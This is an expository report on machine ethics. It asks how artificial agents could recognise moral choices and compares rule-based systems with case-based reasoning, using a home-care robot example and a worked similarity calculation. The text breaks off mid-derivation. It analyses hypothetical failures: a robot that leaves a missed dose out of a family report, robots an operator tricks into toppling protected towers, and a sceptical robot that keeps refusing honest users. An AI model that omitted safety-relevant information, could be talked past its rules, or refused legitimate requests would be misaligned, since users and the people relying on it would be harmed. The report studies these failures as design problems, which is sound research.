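# Can case-based reasoning help artificial agents recognise moral choices?

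## What is the problem of recognising a moral choice?

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they decide what to do. Researchers usually call such a machine an artificial moral agent. Philosophers dispute the name, since many of them hold that a moral agent needs consciousness and intentions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 such systems, uses "ethical machine" instead. This report uses "artificial moral agent" in a modest sense that does not imply an inner life.

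Much of the field's work concerns judgement, such as whether keeping a promise should take priority over avoiding a risk of harm when the two conflict. A machine can use a good answer only if it has recognised that it faces such a choice. Case-based reasoning, in which a system handles a new situation by comparing it with stored ones, is one proposed way for a machine to recognise these choices.

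Suppose a home-care robot looks after a man in his eighties who takes a blood thinner every evening. The robot reminds him, logs the dose and sends his daughter a short summary each night. One evening he forgets the pill, and when the robot mentions it, he answers, "Don't tell my daughter." He gives the robot dozens of instructions a day (close the blinds, don't order that soup again), and this one has the same grammatical form. The robot classifies it as an ordinary instruction and leaves the missed dose out of the summary.

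Adding a perfect moral reasoner to the robot, a module that returns the right answer to any moral problem it receives, would change nothing, because the request went to the part of the software that handles instructions and never reached the module. Briggs makes a closely related point in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. Even with a flawless "black-box" reasoner, a robot would still have to turn low-level perceptions into the morally relevant description that the reasoner takes as its input, and mistakes in that translation can produce unethical behaviour, which he illustrates with a robot and some towers of soda cans. The home-care robot's failure is more basic, because its reasoner receives no description at all, rather than a wrong one.

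People will disagree about what the robot ought to have done. The man may be entitled to his privacy, and one missed pill may matter little. The daughter may be overbearing, or she may be the only person who would spot a pattern. But few would deny that there was a moral choice to make. Leaving the line out may even have been right, in which case the robot did the right thing by luck. Graff (2024) warns against inferring moral competence from a run of right actions, because a machine's non-moral programming may happen to produce the actions that morality requires.

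### Noticing, picking out features, judging

The example involves three tasks. Noticing means realising that the request calls for a moral choice. Picking out the features means finding the facts that count morally for or against each option, such as the man's wish for privacy, his competence to decide, the medical risk and his daughter's reliance on the nightly summary. Judging means deciding from those facts whether each option is right, wrong or permissible.

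People often do the first two tasks together. Someone who passes an injured stranger on the street sees that the injury matters and ignores the day of the week. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how effortless the filtering usually is. But either task can be done without the other. A nurse can sense that something is wrong with a request before she can say what, and a system can list moral features fluently when asked, yet never raise the matter unprompted.

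That last possibility affects how to read the evidence on large language models. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object that most tests of moral reasoning use scenarios whose writers have already removed the irrelevant details, so models have much less need to work out which facts matter. When the researchers gave six models published scenarios of this kind, no model did worse than non-expert humans on any of the skills measured. When they wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than humans at finding the relevant facts.

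A newer result is more encouraging. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 short moral scenarios, first clean and then with added noise: an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. They scored how similar in meaning each model's lists of morally relevant features were before and after. The models' average scores ran from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists drawn from unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. They also caution that a model giving the same generic list every time would look stable, and that skill at analysing written cases does not establish competence in practice. Every prompt also asked for the morally relevant features, which implied that there were some to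 find, and the home-care robot gets no such prompt. The experiment therefore bears on the second task but does not test the first.

### One problem under several names

Writers on this subject use different terms. Graff defines "moral sensitivity" as a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how they are relevant. The two Kilov papers use the term in much the same way. It covers noticing that morality is involved only by implication, since an agent that recognises a feature as morally relevant has presumably noticed this. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz writes of detecting a "morally charged" context. "Moral-choice recognition" is a plainer name for only noticing that morality is involved.

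According to the magazine Yale Scientific, the ethicist Wendell Wallach asks how a machine can recognise that a situation matters morally. He also asks how it can work out which facts bear on the moral choice, whether it has gathered enough of them, and when it has considered everything it should. Wallach calls this the "frames problem", after the older frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is the difficulty of working out what matters to a decision without checking everything.

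His first question is about noticing and the next is about features. The question about sufficiency is easy to overlook and involves both tasks, because an agent that has not noticed a moral choice has no reason to look for the facts that would reveal it. For example, the robot may need to know whether the man has missed other doses this month before it can judge his request, but it will check only if it already suspects that the answer matters.

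### Two ways of being wrong

An agent can make two kinds of error in recognising moral choices. In a miss, it treats a moral choice as an ordinary one, as the robot did with the missed dose. In a false alarm, it treats an ordinary choice as a moral one, as the robot would if it weighed the ethics of not reordering soup.

Owners get annoyed by false alarms and complain about them, but misses tend to go unreported. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up under a cat, which leaps off and sprains its ankle. The robot does not detect the harm, so it cannot learn to avoid causing it again. A recogniser that learns only from reported errors will therefore get much more feedback about its false alarms than about its misses.

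Even an accurate recogniser can raise mostly false alarms if moral choices are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one instruction in 200 raises a moral choice, and that the recogniser catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 instructions, five raise a moral choice, and the recogniser will probably catch them all. It will also flag about 50 ordinary ones, or ten false alarms for every real case. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does harm *m*, a false alarm does harm *f*, and the robot puts the probability of a moral choice at *p*, then flagging is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *f*/(*f* + *m*). If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should flag anything above about 2%. But *m* varies enormously between situations, and the robot cannot estimate it without first working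 out what is at stake.

### Rules and cases

Designers have two broad ways to build a recogniser that people can inspect. One is rule-based knowledge engineering, in which people write expert knowledge down as explicit rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". In one of Graff's examples, a healthcare robot follows a rule to alert the family if a patient refuses a medicine and the refusal raises the risk of a lethal disease. A recognition rule would conclude "this is a moral choice" instead of naming an action.

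A case is a stored record of a real or imagined past situation, what someone did or decided in it, and how that was assessed. Case-based reasoning searches a collection of these records, called the case base, for situations similar to the present one and adapts their conclusions. The robot might hold a record, marked as a moral choice, of a patient who asked a carer to hide a fall from his son. If the robot's similarity measure, the formula that scores how alike two cases are, ranks that record close to the missed dose, the robot has a reason to pause and deliberate, even though nobody wrote a rule about keeping secrets about medication.

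### A gate, or something that runs all the time

What a recogniser has to do depends on how it connects to the rest of the agent. On one view, it is a gate. The agent uses ordinary decision-making software, and the recogniser switches on moral reasoning when it detects a moral choice. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach describes a roboticist's question as, roughly, which responses designers can build in and how the robot will recognise the challenges it needs to deliberate about.

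A gate runs on every choice, so it has to use little computation, and it has to give a yes or a no. It also has to work with whatever the agent knows before any moral reasoning has begun. If the gate relies on surface cues, such as the words "hurt" or "steal", it will miss the sentence "Don't tell my daughter". If it can represent trust and reliance well enough to catch that sentence, it is already doing a good part of the moral reasoning. The gate would also have to check omissions, because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a decision not to act has a moral dimension too. A gate placed in front of the robot's actions, where a designer might naturally put it, would miss the robot's fault, if it was one, of leaving a line out. Checking omissions is difficult because at any moment there are a great many things that a robot is not doing.

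Scheutz starts from the premise that any everyday decision can become morally charged. In his main example, an elder-care robot must consult a remote supervisor before it gives out any medication. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller that the robot knows is harmless, but the wireless connection is down. Giving out a pill is normally a routine task, but without the connection the robot must either break the rule or let the patient suffer.

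He then shows why patching an ordinary decision system does not work. His example is a robot with a rule of the form "in situation S, do action A", where A is morally impermissible in S. The designer adds a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the designer adds inaction to the list and tells the robot to choose the best remaining action. But sometimes every option is on the list. The robot could then choose the action with the highest utility, but its utility function was not built to reflect how bad different moral wrongs are. Scheutz concludes that moral capacities belong deep in the agent's control architecture, with explicit representations of norms and values and the means to reason about them. Wallach's 2009 article similarly recommends making moral propensities integral to the foundations of complex systems.

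The argument is strong against a gate that sorts situations by type or checks only once, when a task begins, but weaker against one that checks again at every step. Such a gate is compatible with Scheutz's premise that any situation can become morally charged, because the premise does not imply that every situation is charged. Each of his patches also assumes that the robot has correctly recognised that it is in S. He sets aside the perceptual abilities the robot would need to see that S is morally charged, and the first open question he lists near the end of his chapter is how to detect a morally charged context.

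Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, take a position between the two views. They use LIDA, a partly implemented model of human cognition in which an agent runs through rapid cycles of sensing, attending and acting. In their account, the agent makes almost all choices, including morally loaded ones, within a single cycle, and values enter through the positive or negative feelings it has learned to associate with what it perceives. Longer deliberation usually starts because a situation seems new. This is plausible for much of human life, but novelty would be a poor trigger for the home-care robot. The man may have said "don't tell my daughter" last month about her birthday present, in which case the request would not seem new.

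### Does the continuous view remove the problem?

A little notation helps here, though it is not Scheutz's. Let the robot score each action *a* in situation *S* as

V(a, S) = N(a, S) + w(S) × M(a, S)

where N is the action's ordinary value (time, energy, doing as the owner asks), M is its moral value, and w is the weight that moral value gets. On the gate view w is 0 until the recogniser fires, and then it is 1. On the continuous view w never falls to zero.

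One advantage of a continuous system is that a weak signal can still change a close decision, whereas a gate discards any signal below its threshold. If the robot detects even a slight risk from the missed dose, that may be enough to make it ask the man whether he would rather tell his daughter himself. Another advantage is that the outcome doesn't depend entirely on one yes-or-no answer at one moment.

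But the robot still has to recognise moral situations. Scheutz notices that the weighting cannot be the same everywhere. Saving energy is a good reason to put off the vacuuming, but no saving should stop a robot from carrying a badly wounded person to hospital. He suggests that the right combination of moral and non-moral costs may depend on the "moral charge" of the situation. If so, w depends on S, and to set it the robot must estimate how morally charged S is, which is recognition with a graded answer instead of a yes or no.

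M poses a more basic difficulty, because the robot has to compute moral value from some list of features. Suppose its designers gave it features for physical injury, theft and damage to property, but none for a person's reliance on a report. When it considers leaving out the line about the pill, every feature is zero, so M is zero and it makes no difference whether w is 1 or 100. The robot still misses the moral choice, even though it has computed a moral value for the omission.

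So the continuous view removes the switch but moves much of the problem to the choice of features. Graff makes this point about machines that follow moral rules. If people supply the relevant features, they have done a crucial part of the moral work. He argues that choosing higher-level features does not help much, because a feature such as "the family is appropriately concerned" leaves open what counts as appropriate concern, which can show in a tone of voice or in how often someone visits. The daughter's case raises the same problem. Before either kind of agent can give any weight to her reliance on the nightly summary, a designer or a learning process has to include that reliance in the robot's description of what her father asked.

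## How do rule-based systems recognise a moral choice?

A rule-based system can recognise only the kinds of moral choice that people have described to it in advance. A knowledge engineer writes those descriptions. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) presents knowledge engineering as a craft, with case studies of programs that had reached expert level in science and medicine. Much of the craft is knowledge acquisition, which the book chapter *Knowledge Engineering* defines as the transfer of problem-solving expertise from a source, such as a human expert, to a program. In the classic approach people write every rule, though some later systems learn principles from judged cases or learn default rules from feedback.

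### From interview to trigger

For the home-care robot, an engineer might start by interviewing nurses, home carers and a pharmacist about when they stop to think before doing what a patient asks. She then chooses a vocabulary, which is the list of facts the robot can represent. Each fact must correspond to something the robot can sense or look up. She writes each rule's trigger conditions in this vocabulary. When the robot is running, its software turns speech and sensor readings into statements in the vocabulary, stores them as the robot's beliefs and compares them with each rule's conditions.

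*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a process for writing rules for a robot that helps people dress. Carers, lawyers, ethicists, users and developers start from broad principles such as autonomy and privacy. They find a practical stand-in for each principle, such as asking for assent for autonomy, and match it to something the robot can do. Then they draft a simple rule and look for the concerns it raises. One draft, based on autonomy, has the robot open the curtains whenever the user asks. But the user may be half dressed, so the rule needs an exception for privacy. In the finished version, which *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives in full, if the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens the curtains.

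In this example, people noticed the moral choice while they were designing the robot. The robot only checks whether the user is undressed or distressed. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) say openly in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* that the human stakeholders make the moral choice and the agent carries it out using rules they wrote beforehand. This is a sensible way to build a dressing robot, but the process ends when nobody in the group raises a further concern, so what the robot's rules cover depends on what the group thought of.

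Rules of this type govern how a system responds to particular conditions, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, and do not set its overall goals. The response is normally an action. To turn such a rule into a recogniser, the engineer can replace the action with a flag:

when UserInstruction and doseMissed and asksToWithhold then FlagMoralChoice

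The robot checks this rule when it receives an instruction. The rule applies if the robot believes that the man has missed a dose and that he is asking it to keep something from someone. It applies when he says "Don't tell my daughter" on the evening he forgets his pill.

Suppose that a week later he takes his blood thinner twice by mistake and says the same four words. The rule does not fire because he has not missed a dose, although the double dose may be the more dangerous error. The engineer can widen the condition to cover any dosing mistake. Then one evening he forgets the pill and says, "Just put down that I took it." The rule fails again, because he is asking the robot to record something false rather than to withhold something.

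Nothing alerts the robot to these gaps. Many rule-based systems make a closed-world assumption, treating any statement missing from their beliefs as false. If the robot fails to sense a fact, or has no word for it, it carries on as if the fact did not hold. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described a similar weakness in the expert systems of their day, which focused on a single task and often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge.

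### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

An engineer can repair each gap once she knows about it, but finding the gaps requires getting more knowledge from people, which is slow. Researchers call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, describes it as the main reason expert systems never became widespread.

Writing the rules is difficult partly because experts often cannot say what they notice. *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that every serious computer chess project had human advisers, yet no good chess program relies mainly on rules that came from them. An experienced carer may have the same trouble. She can hear at once that "Don't tell my daughter" is different from "Don't order that soup", but if the engineer asks her why, she may say that the first request involved medicine, and the engineer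 will write a rule about medicine. She may actually have responded to the man's tone, or to the fact that he had never asked for secrecy before.

Experts may also disagree. Many American knowledge engineers followed a recipe that included avoiding problems on which experts disagree about the right answer, which would rule out much of ethics. Recognition may be easier than judgement, because carers who disagree about what to tell the daughter could still agree that the request needs thought.

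*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a software tool for checking rules and a small study in which eight specialists (among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers) wrote 233 rules. The researchers and participants found 40 problems in these rules, such as conflicts. The participants found the work challenging and time-consuming, but much of their frustration came from the tool, which did not point out basic errors such as an undefined event. The study is therefore better evidence that writing rules is laborious than that moral knowledge cannot be put into words.

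Exceptions make rules harder to write. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but forbids the call if the person does not assent. The exception is meant to protect autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help even when the person urgently needs it.

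One can fix this by applying the ban only when the person is responsive. That makes the rule longer, and the robot must now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether anyone answers. Even then, someone confused by a head injury might answer and refuse help, and the revised rule would still forbid the call for a minute. Each new exception can require the robot to detect something new and can have exceptions of its own.

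An engineer might never finish the list. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Townsend and colleagues (2022) cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone can formulate a fully qualified moral rule, let alone learn or reason with one. Recognising a moral choice is easier than these remarks suggest, because the system only has to flag the situation and doesn't have to decide the right response. But it still needs conditions that cover every kind of situation it should flag.

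### Would "prevent harm" do the job?

An engineer might try to replace the growing list with one broad rule, such as "flag any situation in which someone may come to harm". That rule is quick to write. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) examines what a healthcare robot would need in order to follow a principle of this kind, and most of the requirements it lists are for perception and background knowledge.

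A rule-based robot first needs a "harm ontology", a structured catalogue of the ways people can be hurt. A robot vacuum that bumps someone's toe causes a brief inconvenience, while a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly shopper's walker may cause a serious injury. The catalogue also has to include emotional, financial and reputational harms, which a camera can't see.

The system must then connect the catalogue to the scene in front of it. One of the researchers is developing a system in which computer vision identifies objects, people and their vulnerabilities, and a network of stored relationships links them to possible hazards. In this approach, danger depends on both the object and the person. A kitchen knife, for instance, is more dangerous to the man on blood thinners than to his daughter, so the system must recognise his vulnerability as well as the knife.

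The robot also needs a "sphere of responsibility". An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing accidents on the floor above, but if it perceives an accident there, perhaps it should call an ambulance. Failing to finish a task can also count as causing harm. Hutler and colleagues argue that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient causes the resulting infection rather than merely allowing it. By the same reasoning, a home-care robot that has taken on the nightly summary might cause harm by leaving out a line.

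Finally, the robot has to identify what the harm is for. A surgeon's incision damages the body, but it is no reason to stop an operation the patient has agreed to. An accidental nick in an artery is a reason to stop. A recogniser that flagged all tissue damage would raise a false alarm at every incision.

The paper is theoretical and reports no tests, and its "moral vision" system was still in development. Some of its requirements, such as deciding which trade-offs are acceptable, are more a matter of judgement than recognition. But a robot would need much of the catalogue, and the perception that goes with it, to apply even the bare rule "flag possible harm".

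### Briggs's robot and the can towers

Briggs's 2012 paper argues that these difficulties can arise even without a vague concept like harm. He imagines a robot with a single moral rule, which forbids it to topple any tower of soda cans that its operator does not own. A perfect reasoner for this rule is trivial to build, so any mistake must come from the description that the reasoner receives. The paper's robots are all hypothetical, and Briggs took no measurements.

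He calls the first one M1. It stands in a room with towers of different colours and has information about who owns each one. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and the operator owns the rest. When the operator tells M1 to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then uses simple movement commands to turn M1 towards the red tower and tells it to go straight. M1 drives into the tower. It cannot infer that going straight will knock the tower down, so it treats the command as ordinary movement.

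The programmer can add the missing inference that going straight when a tower is directly ahead will knock it down. But the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If the robot can also throw objects, move towers or repaint them, the programmer needs many more inferences. Repainting would be especially awkward because M1 infers a tower's owner from its colour.

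Even if the programmer somehow wrote every inference, the robot would face the frame problem, since it could not check every consequence to find the few that matter. Briggs recounts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of three robots. R1 fails because it overlooks a basic implication of its own action. R1D1 fails to act because it is still deducing irrelevant implications, and R2D1 because it is still listing the implications it has decided to ignore. M1 resembles R1, and an M1 with a complete set of inferences would risk ending up like R1D1. Even four movement commands allow just over a million (4¹⁰) sequences of ten commands, and any of them might end with the red tower on the floor.

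The robot could avoid considering every sequence by simulating only its next movement and checking whether a protected tower falls. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides from a talk by the computer scientist Louise Dennis, includes a robot design that pairs an ethical decision module with a simulation module. Simulation would probably have saved the red tower from M1. It would help less in the home-care case, because a physical simulator does not predict what a daughter will do when her father's summary looks normal.

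Briggs next lets the operator talk to the robot, and the operator lies. The new robot, GI-1 (for "gullible idiot"), has the inference that M1 lacked, but it accepts everything it is told as true. When the operator says that its sensor is faulty and that the tower ahead is really green, GI-1 drives into the tower. GI-2 gives its own sensors priority over the operator's word, so the operator instead claims that the owner has given him the red tower. The sensors can't check that claim, and GI-2 drives into the tower too.

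The next robot, GI/PS-1, adds a "paranoid skeptic". Once the operator gives it an unethical order, it no longer accepts anything he says as true. The dishonest operator can no longer trick it into missing a moral choice, as he could with the gullible robots, but honest users soon complain. Someone who forgets which tower is whose and gives one bad order cannot correct the mistake by explaining it, so the robot keeps raising false alarms.

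Briggs suggests that the robot should ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises that his command would destroy the tower, and still wants to go ahead. If the robot pointed out that going straight would knock over the red tower, an honest operator would apologise and withdraw the command. Briggs admits that this is circular, since the robot would be judging the operator's honesty from more of his own statements.

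He also considers the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for a counter of simulated "guilt", which makes a robot more cautious each time one of its actions is found to be unethical. That could help with known mistakes, but M1 would not detect a mistake unless somebody reported it.

One imagined counterexample is enough to support Briggs's claim that a perfect moral reasoner does not guarantee ethical behaviour, but it does not show how often such failures would happen in a real home or hospital. It also is not evidence against rules in particular, because a case-based robot that stored "go straight" as just another movement command would hit the tower too.

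### What written rules make possible

If the home-care robot ignores the double dose, the engineer can read the rule, see that it mentions only missed doses, and correct it. A nurse or a lawyer can also read the rule and object to it before anyone switches the robot on. A network trained on examples contains no comparable rule they could read.

Software can also check written rules in ways that people would find tedious or impossible. Calinescu and colleagues show one tool finding a conflict in the rules for their care robot. If a person on the floor refuses help and the smoke alarm then goes off, one rule requires an emergency call while another forbids it. A different tool finds the problem with the unconscious person by comparing the rules with what people have said the robot must remain able to do. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a design in which the robot finishes fetching ingredients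 before it deals with a fall, and the verification software produces a step-by-step example in which the call for help comes after the four-minute limit.

This kind of checking works best in a narrow domain, where the engineer can list the relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no beliefs give 1,024 combinations, and a computer can test them all. In her slides, Dennis describes checking that an autonomous aircraft would land on a road only if no field was available. Emergency landing has a limited set of options, which are easier to list than the requests an old man might make over breakfast, and aviation experts can say a good deal about which options are worse.

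### JUNO and the problem of context

One way to address the brittleness of rules is to let them change with the circumstances. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues present such a reasoner, JUNO, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. Each context has a guard, a logical condition such as "it is night", and a set of changes to make when the guard is true. On every cycle, JUNO takes in new beliefs, resets to its default values, applies the changes for each context whose guard is true, and then works out which actions are permissible.

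In one of the paper's smart-home examples, being able to see normally has a value of 10 and using electricity has a value of −1, so turning on a light in a dark room has a net value of 9. At night, when people are asleep, the value of seeing drops to 0, and the same action has a net value of −1. The context can also change what a moral principle permits. When JUNO uses a principle from Kant against treating people merely as means, it may switch on a games console to quiet the children while a parent wraps their presents, because the children benefit from the wrapping. The principle forbids switching it on to let the parent watch television.

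JUNO therefore avoids applying one fixed set of values everywhere, but it does only a little of the work of detecting the context. It deduces which contexts apply by using guards that people wrote beforehand to check a set of statements. Dennis and colleagues assume that other software outside the agent has already assembled these statements. In the case of a fire, JUNO has hardly anything to deduce, because the context applies as soon as the statement "fire" arrives.

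JUNO also has no step that separates moral choices from ordinary ones, since it passes all its options through the ethical reasoner. It depends instead on having the right contexts and values. For example, its model for the case study infers that children who are not noisy are quiet, and counts quiet as a benefit while a parent watches television. If the children went silent because one of them was choking, JUNO would still count the silence as a benefit unless it had a statement about the choking and a context to match.

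Formal verification does not close this gap. Dennis and colleagues proved automatically that whenever their agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. Such proofs are useful because plausible values can produce surprising results. Dennis's slides include a "smart home that would not evacuate", in which people can leave only if they can see. Suppose a fire starts at night with the lights off, and seeing has a value of 0. Ordering an evacuation achieves nothing in the dark, and turning on the lights subtracts 1 from the balance and adds nothing. The reasoner approves only actions with a positive balance, so it does neither.

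A proof can rule out that kind of failure, but only for cases where the agent believes there is a fire. If a smoke detector has a flat battery, the agent can let the house burn without violating the property. Dennis lists "situational awareness" among the open questions at the end of her slides, by which she means getting the information that ethical reasoning needs before it can start.

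## How could case-based reasoning recognise a moral choice?

The home-care robot's rule about missed doses did nothing when the man took his pill twice, because a rule applies only when all of its conditions hold. A stored case can be useful even when it only partly matches the new situation.

### The four-step cycle

Case-based reasoning grew out of research on human memory. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people store what they know about stereotyped events, such as a visit to the doctor, as "scripts" that lead them to expect what comes next. Watson and Marir (1994) report in *Case-based reasoning* that experiments showed scripts did not fully explain memory, because people confused events with similar scripts and might mix up a doctor's office with a dentist's. Schank then developed a theory of memory in which a new situation reminds a person of earlier ones and each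 experience can change how the memory is organised. In the early 1980s Janet Kolodner, a member of his group at Yale, used this theory to build the first case-based system, CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, set out the cycle that later researchers treat as standard:

1. Retrieve the stored case or cases most similar to the new situation.
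2. Reuse what they contain to propose an answer.
3. Revise the answer if it turns out to be wrong.
4. Retain whatever may help with later problems.

In one of their examples, a doctor examining a patient remembers someone with similar symptoms whom he treated two weeks earlier, and reuses that diagnosis and treatment. If the treatment fails, he revises it, and either way he remembers the episode.

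To use the cycle for recognition, a designer gives each case the label "moral" or "ordinary" instead of a diagnosis. The robot retrieves the cases most similar to the current situation and copies the label of the nearest one. Aamodt and Plaza call this a trivial type of reuse, because the system has nothing to adapt. A person later confirms or corrects the label, and the robot stores the situation with its final label.

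Labelling a case as a moral choice does not require a judgement about what anyone should do. A record of a patient asking a carer to hide a fall from a nurse might also include the carer's decision to tell the nurse and her colleagues' approval. The recogniser ignores both. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes researchers who argue that people can agree on particular cases even where they would struggle to agree on principles. They want their collection of cases to guide how an AI responds, which requires people to agree on judgements, and agreeing on a label should be easier.

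The cycle starts when someone presents a problem, which makes it a poor fit for recognition in one respect. A patient comes to a doctor, or a customer reports a broken printer to a help-desk program. But nobody presents "Don't tell my daughter" to the robot as a problem, so the robot has to run the retrieval step on every instruction and omission, as any gate would.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle if the records are simple. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) notes that the time needed to check every stored case grows in proportion to the number of cases. Even so, ten thousand cases with four features each need only forty thousand small comparisons. Comparing whole structures, such as who has promised what to whom, takes much longer, so some systems use a quick comparison of surface features to find candidates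 and then compare only those in depth. The quick comparison may discard a case that has different surface features but a matching structure.

### The missed dose, worked through

To find the nearest case, the robot needs a similarity measure. A common one compares two situations feature by feature and takes a weighted average. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the similarity between a new situation *x* and a stored case *c* is

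sim(x, c) = Σ wᵢ × (1 − |xᵢ − cᵢ|) / Σ wᵢ

where xᵢ and cᵢ are the values of feature *i* in the two situations and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. The match on each feature is 1 minus the difference, so identical values give 1 and opposite values give 0. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers choose four features and store four cases:

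| | Health risk | Request for secrecy | Refusal of care | Third person affected | Label | Similarity to missed dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| New situation: missed dose | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | |
| Case A: refused medicine | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | moral | 0.36 |
| Case B: hiding a fall from a nurse | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | moral | 0.88 |
| Case C: closing the blinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ordinary | 0.40 |
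| Case D: routine dose reminder | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ordinary | 0.60 |

The man's request carries a moderate health risk, asks for secrecy and affects his daughter. It doesn't count as a refusal of care, because he only forgot the pill. The weights add up to 1, so the robot can skip the division. Compared with Case B, the health risk differs by 0.3, which gives a match of 0.7, and the other features match exactly:

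0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.88

Case A matches only on health risk, so it scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Case D has the same health risk as the missed dose and also involves no refusal, so it scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.60. Case B is the nearest and is labelled "moral", so the robot flags a moral choice.

Case A is a moral choice about medicine, but it scores lower than Case C, closing the blinds, because the formula counts a feature missing from both cases as a similarity. Neither the missed dose nor closing the blinds involves a refusal of care, and that alone adds 0.2 to Case C's score.

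Watson and Marir say the biggest problem with this method is choosing the weights. A designer who cares most about patient safety might raise the weight on health risk to 0.8 and cut the others to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Case B then scores 0.76 and Case D scores 0.85, so the robot treats the request like a routine reminder and misses the moral choice. The designer has confused a feature's moral importance with its weight, which sets how much the feature counts towards two situations being alike. The missed dose and the routine reminder carry the same health risk, so a heavier weight on health risk makes them look more alike.

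Systems can also learn weights from feedback. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report experiments by Wilke and Bergmann in which learning weights to minimise the cost of errors led to less costly decisions than learning them to maximise accuracy. Minimising the cost of errors would suit a recogniser that does more harm by missing a moral choice than by raising a false alarm.

Aamodt and Plaza expect a typical case to hold much richer information than the rows in the table do. They note that systems using bare lists of feature values need relatively many examples to make up for their lack of background knowledge. A newer option is to store cases as text. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) sets out the same four steps for agents built on large language models. Besides a weighted sum, it describes comparing cases by their embeddings, which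 are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The robot could then compare a written account of the evening with written accounts of earlier ones. Nobody would have to score the health risk by hand, but it would be harder to see why two accounts were rated as similar.

### Why the case base needs ordinary cases

The case base should include ordinary cases as well as moral ones. Without Cases C and D, the only label the robot could copy would be "moral". A routine reminder to take a pill would score 0.76 against the refused medicine, its nearest remaining neighbour, and the robot would stop to deliberate before giving it. With Case D, the reminder has an exact match and passes as ordinary. A designer could instead store only moral cases and flag anything that scores above a cut-off, but then a single cut-off would have to suit every kind of situation.

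The most useful ordinary cases are those that resemble moral ones. Suppose the man asks the robot not to tell his daughter about her birthday present. The request involves secrecy and a third person but no health risk or refusal, so its values are (0, 1, 0, 1). It scores 0.68 against Case B and 0.60 against the blinds, so the robot raises a false alarm. A carer corrects the label, and the robot stores the request as Case E, an ordinary case. The next birthday secret will match Case E exactly. The missed dose scores 0.80 against Case E but 0.88 against Case B, so the robot still flags it.

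The correction also affects requests that have nothing to do with birthdays. Requests for secrecy that affect a third person and involve no refusal are now closer to Case E than to Case B if their health risk is below 0.4. If the designers scored a missed blood-pressure tablet at 0.3, the robot would have flagged a request to hide it before the correction but would not flag it afterwards. Adding another case can fix that too, but only if someone notices the error.

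The robot could collect ordinary cases from the dozens of ordinary instructions it handles each day, but it can't safely label everything in its log "ordinary". In the original example, it handled "Don't tell my daughter" as an ordinary instruction. If it had stored the request with that label, the next identical request would have scored 1.00 against it, and the robot would have repeated its mistake. Aamodt and Plaza recommend marking a case as unevaluated until the result arrives, which in medicine can take months. For a recogniser the result may never arrive, since misses tend to go unreported, so someone would have to review at least a sample of the log.

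### How strong a resemblance is enough?

Copying the nearest label treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The threshold introduced earlier does not, and it follows from comparing expected costs. As before, *p* is the probability of a moral choice, *f* the cost of a false alarm and *m* the cost of a miss. If the robot flags the situation, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)f. If it doesn't flag the situation, the expected cost is pm. Flagging is therefore better when

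(1 − p)f < pm

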